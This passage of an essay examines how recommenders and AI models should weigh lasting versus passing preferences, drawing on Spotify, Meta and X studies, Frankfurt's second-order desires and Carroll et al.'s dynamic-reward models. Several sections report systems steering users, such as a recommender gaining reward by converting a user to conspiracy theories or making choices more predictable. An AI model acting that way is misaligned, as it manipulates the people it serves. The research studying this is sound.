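Seasonal preferences are also a problem, as they are for discounting, because the estimated effect of last December's sessions fades before the next December. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the basic rate μ vary with the calendar. That could explain why she visits more in December, but not what she wants to hear then, because μ doesn't depend on the content.

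Research at Meta offers a partial test of whether value brings people back. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, showed users one of three questions right after a video and then predicted whether they would return the next day. They compared predictions based on behavior and background information with predictions that also used the answer:

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
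|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Whether the video was worth their time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| How well the video matched their interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Knowing whether people found a video worth their time did not improve predictions of whether they would return the next day. This is a reason not to use next-day return as a measure of value. It doesn't refute Agarwal and colleagues, whose model allows impulse to drive next-day visits and value to matter over a longer period. One video is also a small part of anyone's experience of a platform.

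When people said they were likely to return, they often did. But when Meta predicted people's answers and used them to adjust its ranking in a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 percent. One possible explanation is that the answer depends more on the person than on the video, since somebody who opens the app every day will expect to return whatever she has just watched. The adjustments may also have been too small to have much effect. Users marked 2.6 percent fewer videos as "not interested", so the adjusted ranking seems to have removed some unwanted content. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any long-term effect on value.

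### Telling Spotify to ignore the sleep music

Spotify's control for excluding music is mainly for music played on particular occasions rather than on impulse. It began with an employee who worked on recommendations and played ambient music to fall asleep. Sleep music made up more than 30 percent of the employee's listening, so their weekly playlist of new discoveries filled up with soft piano and synthesizers. During the day, they preferred electronic dance music, funk and West African songs. Spotify found that millions of listeners used music for purposes such as sleep or work, and that these listeners used its recommendations less than others did.

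In February 2023, the company added a menu option that excludes a playlist from the listener's taste profile. Engineers applied the exclusion in the shared systems that supply the profile to most of the app, so teams didn't have to rebuild individual features. These systems include the ones that track recent plays, favorite artists and each listener's position in a mathematical map of musical taste. Lists such as "Recently Played" still include the excluded music because they are supposed to show what the person played.

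The engineers also had to decide what one click should mean:

- It covers past plays as well as future ones. Otherwise a year of white noise could affect recommendations for months.
- It covers only plays from that playlist, so the same song still counts when the listener plays it elsewhere.
- It doesn't extend to similar music, because the engineers didn't want to guess what else the listener would like to exclude.

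These rules work well for a bedtime playlist or a collection of children's songs, but less well for a dinner guest who picks songs one at a time. According to VICE's *Spotify Now Lets You Stop Songs From Affecting Your 'Taste' Algorithm* (2025), listeners have also been able to exclude single tracks since 1 October 2025. Ruth can now exclude her guest's choices, but if she likes one of those songs, her own plays of it will count for less too. On a shared account, the control helps only if she can tell which playlists or tracks are the other person's.

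Excluding music also discards useful information. Ruth has a durable preference for piano music, but only at bedtime. A service that recorded the time could suggest more piano at eleven at night and none at breakfast, while exclusion just reduces the piano music's influence on her profile. Likewise, if Ruth excludes her carols in January and forgets about it, they will have little influence on her recommendations in December, when she would want them to.

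Spotify reports that more than 20 million people have used the feature. On average, they played about 4 percent more recommended music than before and nearly 10 percent more music overall. These figures don't show how much of the increase the feature caused, because people who correct their profile may have been becoming more interested in the service anyway. Spotify also ran a randomized test before the launch, but it reports only that people who used the feature listened to more, not how much more.

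### Asking or watching?

Few people correct a system even when prompted. In Spotify's test, a message about the new control appeared on about 100 playlists, such as "Deep Sleep", whose listeners seemed especially likely to want it. About 12 percent of users clicked the button that opened the menu, and some of them may not have excluded anything.

*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants would pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they could benefit. A service therefore can't assume that people who leave the settings alone are satisfied.

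Watching people produces far more data, but some of what they do is an attempt to correct the system. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which 750 people used a specially built music player and changed their behavior according to how they thought the recommendations worked. Outside the laboratory, a listener might skip a song she likes so that the service doesn't offer her too many similar ones. A learner that interprets every skip as dislike will misjudge her taste.

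Asking people about their preferences is also biased toward the moment. Bakhshi and colleagues asked their question directly after the video, while the viewer's emotional response was fresh, to avoid errors of memory. This timing is sensible for measuring a reaction to the video, but it may distort predictions of next month's preferences, just as hungry office workers let their current hunger influence their choice of next week's snack. A platform could ask some people again a week later and check which answers had changed.

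Meta's survey model uses a small number of survey answers to learn which signals in many users' behavior indicate a real interest. The same approach could help identify durable preferences if the survey asked people a month later whether they still wanted a kind of video, although Meta has not reported testing this.

Services also differ in how long they apply a correction. Social Media Today reports that Meta's "Show Less" button lowers a reel's ranking score only temporarily. Spotify exclusions and edits to interest lists in Meta's CLEAR system last until the user reverses them. A temporary correction suits a passing annoyance, and a permanent one suits music that somebody else always chooses. Ruth would need a different option, such as "not until next December", to avoid carols in January.

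## Should a system serve the preferences that last?

A service that could perfectly separate Ruth's durable preferences from her passing ones would still have to decide which to act on. Her durable preferences better predict what she will choose next month, but acting on them is not necessarily better for her, and she may not even be glad to have them.

Someone who has smoked for twenty years has a durable preference for cigarettes, since he wants them in every season and mood. Ruth's habit of watching gossip videos for an hour each night may outlast many tastes that she is happy with. Some brief preferences should come before lasting ones. If Ruth breaks her ankle on a camping trip, she wants a painkiller and the nearest hospital, although she will want neither a few months later. After a death in the family, she may want silence for a month, and a music service that kept offering her the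 dance music she has loved for years would serve her badly, even though it matched her lasting taste.

In these cases, how long the consequences last seems to matter more than how long the preference lasts. A mortgage runs for decades, so Ruth's usual attitude to risk should count more than how nervous she felt this morning. A painkiller works for a few hours, so what matters is her preference during those hours.

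### Wanting to want something

That rule doesn't help the smoker, because his desire for cigarettes lasts as long as the harm they do. If he wishes he didn't want them, that wish is a reason not to serve the desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such wishes in 1971. In his definitions, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. An example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout is wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt was most interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

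Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who both want to take a drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire not to take it to win, while the "wanton" addict doesn't care which desire wins. They might buy the drug equally often, so their purchases wouldn't distinguish them. But a shopping app that reminded them both to buy more would work against a preference that only the unwilling addict has, which is for his desire to abstain to win.

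Endorsement gives better answers than durability in all these cases. The smoker who wants to quit doesn't endorse his craving, so an assistant has a reason not to encourage it. Ruth, lying in a tent with a broken ankle, wants what happens next to depend on her pain, and she would say the same a year later. Endorsement also allows habits that other people might disapprove of, so if Ruth enjoys the gossip and doesn't want to stop, how she uses the hour is up to her.

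### Does endorsement depend on the occasion?

An old objection is that there is no clear reason for a second-order desire to have more authority than a first-order one. If it needs approval from a third-order desire, that one needs approval too, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply, structural and procedural. Roughly, autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together in structural accounts, and on how she came to have them in procedural accounts. The paper argues that neither kind easily accommodates the dynamics of how people attribute autonomy.

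For a learner, the more pressing problem is that endorsement can change from one day to the next. Ruth may decide on Sunday evening that the gossip videos waste her life, then decide just as sincerely on Wednesday, after a terrible day at work, that she deserves an hour of them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that the question itself can change the answer. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. An assistant that asks Ruth whether she is happy with her "screen time" likewise suggests an answer through its choice of words.

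The kidney studies show that even careful moral judgments can change within two weeks. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI system should follow the earlier judgment, the later one or neither depends on why the judgment changed. But they point out that choices alone reveal little about the reason.

Broader standards appear to be steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave. Of these people, 488 (92 percent) agreed or strongly agreed that the description still represented their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, especially requests for honesty and politeness, and they might apply the same description differently in a hard case. Still, 22 months is far longer than a mood lasts. A service could ask Ruth about the gossip on several separate evenings and give more weight to any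 attitude that recurs. It would then be using durability to check what she endorses, without assuming that she endorses every desire that lasts.

### A model in which the person can change

A person may also endorse conflicting preferences at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food.

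To study such cases, they extend the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. In the ordinary version, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the system tries to maximize the total. A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the world:

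chance of the next world and person = T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a)

total reward = Σ R_θ(s, a, s′), added over all steps

The difficulty is to decide which θ belongs in the second formula. Four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare answer it by choosing a self:

- The *initial* self, as the person was at the start, scores every step.
- The *current* self scores each step as it happens.
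- The *final* self looks back and scores everything.
- A *privileged* self, which the designer considers the right one, scores every step.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person now, so in practice it mixes preferences with hunger, moods and mistaken beliefs. Some apparent conflicts between selves disappear once a learner separates preferences from these other influences. Ruth's preference for breakfast hasn't changed just because she doesn't want a second one. Alice's conflict might also partly disappear if she wants fast food only when she is tired. Other conflicts remain even when both selves are rested and well informed.

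### Ten recommendations for Bob

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and being shown a conspiracy theory −100. The believer gives them −100 and 100. Over ten steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

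| Whose evaluation counts | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 100 | −1,000 |
| Current self at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Final self | 100 | 1,000 |
| Privileged self, if the designer picks the believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If the current self counts, the system loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine, so it does best by converting Bob, even though he objected at the start. If the final self counts, the system has an even stronger reason to convert him, because the believer also approves of the first step in retrospect.

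Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these objectives. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long period resembles the current-self objective, because it scores each step by the user's state at the time. Standard training on human feedback resembles the final-self objective, because people judge a response after it has had a chance to persuade them. Training a reward model once and then optimizing against it for a long time resembles the initial-self objective. Each comparison depends on simplifying assumptions about the method.

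Changing the example's invented numbers doesn't remove the problem. If the original Bob gives the conspiracy theories −1,000, converting him isn't worthwhile under the current-self objective over ten steps, but it is over thirteen. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

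Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A headline that tricks people into clicking can score best at first but reduce their trust in the service later, and a system that considers only the immediate result will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such headlines.

### Could a designer just protect the original self?

The initial-self objective works well in Bob's case. But if he had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and convert him again whenever he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A system that treats old, stable preferences as the true ones is particularly prone to it. Ruth ate lamb for years before she gave up meat, and an assistant that served her earlier preferences would try to get her to eat it again.

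Serving the initial self can even change the person. In an example based on one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he hates it. He now wants to stop, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial self would still approve.

Favoring one self's preferences over another's requires a judgment about which self is right, and that judgment can't be derived from the mathematics. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but is glad of once she is energized. The numbers and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, yet any formula that uses only the numbers must treat both cases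 alike. A designer could add information, such as whether the system deceived anyone, but would then have to decide what counts as deception and how much it matters.

The remaining four objectives try to limit the system's influence:

- One uses the selves the person would have had without the system.
- Another forbids any influence on how she changes.
- A third looks only one step ahead.
- The last, called *ParetoUD*, allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that no other improves on for one self without making it worse for another.

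ParetoUD protects Bob completely, because his original self gives any policy that includes a conspiracy theory a lower total than doing nothing. For the same reason, it forbids Diana's trainer from nudging her even once. In four of the five examples Carroll and colleagues worked through, the system does nothing or keeps the default. They conclude that designers must choose between building systems that do very little and judging which influence is acceptable.

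The comparison with doing nothing is also less clear for a real product. A music app has to put some song first, and that choice may affect what Ruth likes. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should govern a system's influence on preferences, since they can't eliminate it. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection by the people who undergo them. The last condition raises the question again of whether to ask Ruth on Sunday or on Wednesday.

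### Making people easier to predict

A service that rewards stable preferences also creates an incentive to make people's choices more predictable. Suppose Ruth orders lamb in 73 percent of her choices between lamb and chickpea curry. Even a perfect model of her taste can predict only 73 percent of those orders correctly. But if the app keeps putting lamb first until she orders it 95 percent of the time, its accuracy rises to 95 percent.

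Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the first way of improving accuracy *learning* and the second *steering*. *Performative Power* (2022) separates the two in a simple equation. In words:

error after launch = error on people as they were + change in error because people respond

In Ruth's case, this is 27 percent minus 22 percentage points, or 5 percent. The paper notes that a firm with enough influence may "steer the population towards more predictable behavior". A test of whether a learned preference still holds six months later would not detect this steering, because Ruth's preference for lamb would last even though the app had helped to create it.

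The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that recommenders gain by making their users more predictable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that when a system keeps learning, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that score well. A model trained once on old records cannot steer anyone during training. The incentive to steer people appears when training rewards the system for how they behave after its earlier suggestions.

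Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a possible safeguard in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on past interactions to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They then penalized changes that differed too much from those they considered safe, such as the changes people would have undergone anyway. The method worked on simulated users, whose preferences followed rules the researchers had written. This shows that such changes can be estimated if people behave like the simulated users, but not that commercial recommenders cause them.

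### Do these systems change what people want?

Gauthier and colleagues report newer evidence from real people. In their seven-week experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not cause a comparable shift in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow the conservative activist accounts they had started following when the algorithm was on.

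Those follows would look like a durable interest to a learner. The interest's origin doesn't make it illegitimate, because people also acquire lasting interests from newspapers and friends. Party loyalty, however, stayed the same, and the University of St.Gallen suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer to change than opinions about current issues.

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again.

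But most of that gap seems to come from the human conversations. In the AI group, 358 of the 529 people, or 67.7 percent, chose the AI before the conversation, and that share rose by only about 2 points afterward. In the human group, the share choosing the AI fell from 62.2 to 45.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently, but it suggests that a short conversation with a stranger changed people's minds more than one with an AI did.

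The participants also answered immediately, so Shi and colleagues ran a longer study with OpenAI to check whether the effect was more than a recent impression. For 28 days, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, on topics that depended on their group:

| Topic | Would choose AI for personal matters, before | After | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
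| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations changed people's stated preferences. But the second survey came at the end of the month of daily use, so it doesn't show whether the change would last another month without the conversations. The analysis also covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and Shi and colleagues didn't observe whom participants turned to in daily life.

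A preference can also grow while the pleasure behind it fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points.

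Yet people who talked to the warm versions became more interested in future AI companionship. Their sadness when conversations ended grew slightly faster than in the other groups, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. The month of conversations did not detectably improve psychological or social health. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and the changes were only a few points. Even so, a learner that gave the most weight to lasting preferences would favor the wish for more conversations over the declining enjoyment of them. Kirk and colleagues warn that the brief ratings typically used to train AI overestimate how much people will like this warmth in the long run.

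### Deferring, asking and undoing

The simplest policy is to do what the person wants now. This works well for everyday requests, because mistakes do little harm and Ruth should be able to overrule an old note about herself. If she wants two lines today, the assistant shouldn't refuse because she has read long answers for years. Alice is a harder case, because she foresaw the later request and asked the assistant to resist it. An assistant that always does what the person wants now can't help people keep resolutions like hers.

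Designers could also ask people about their *meta-preferences*, their preferences about what they come to want and how systems influence it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of Facebook users telling Meta how many hours they would like to spend there over the coming month, so that its recommender can take their answers into account. The paper notes that the company has a financial interest in some answers and that it may be wrong to honor others. For example, a person might ask an app to help her starve herself. Asking lets users make some of the decisions, but the designer still has to decide which answers to accept.

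Keeping choices reversible makes it less important to judge correctly which of a person's preferences to serve. Alice's assistant could let her cancel her rule about fast food, but only from the following day. A craving would usually pass before then, but she would still want the change if she had really changed her mind. The delay is a modest test of whether a preference lasts, for one kind of decision, and at most Alice misses pizza for one evening. A delay wouldn't suit an emergency, and some effects can't be undone. Switching off the algorithm on X, for example, didn't remove the accounts people had followed because of it.

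### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. People construct them from reasons and values, they change with the context, and one person's values may not be comparable on a common scale. A single score also leaves out why somebody wants something. The paper proposes that a system with a narrow task should follow standards for that task, that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

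This explains several cases that a ranking by durability gets wrong. A good human assistant calls an ambulance without consulting her employer's usual tastes, and doesn't leave cigarettes on the desk of someone who is trying to quit. She also wouldn't try to simplify her employer's wishes to make her own job easier, which directly answers the problem of steering.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the proposal as a research agenda, and it leaves many questions open. People disagree about how far a good assistant should go in protecting someone from herself, so one assistant might order Alice's pizza while another lectures her about it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values change between generations and after sudden shifts in circumstances, so the standards will also need revision. Even an ideal assistant whose role includes respecting Ruth's wishes has to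 learn what they are, such as whether she still eats lamb, before ordering her dinner.
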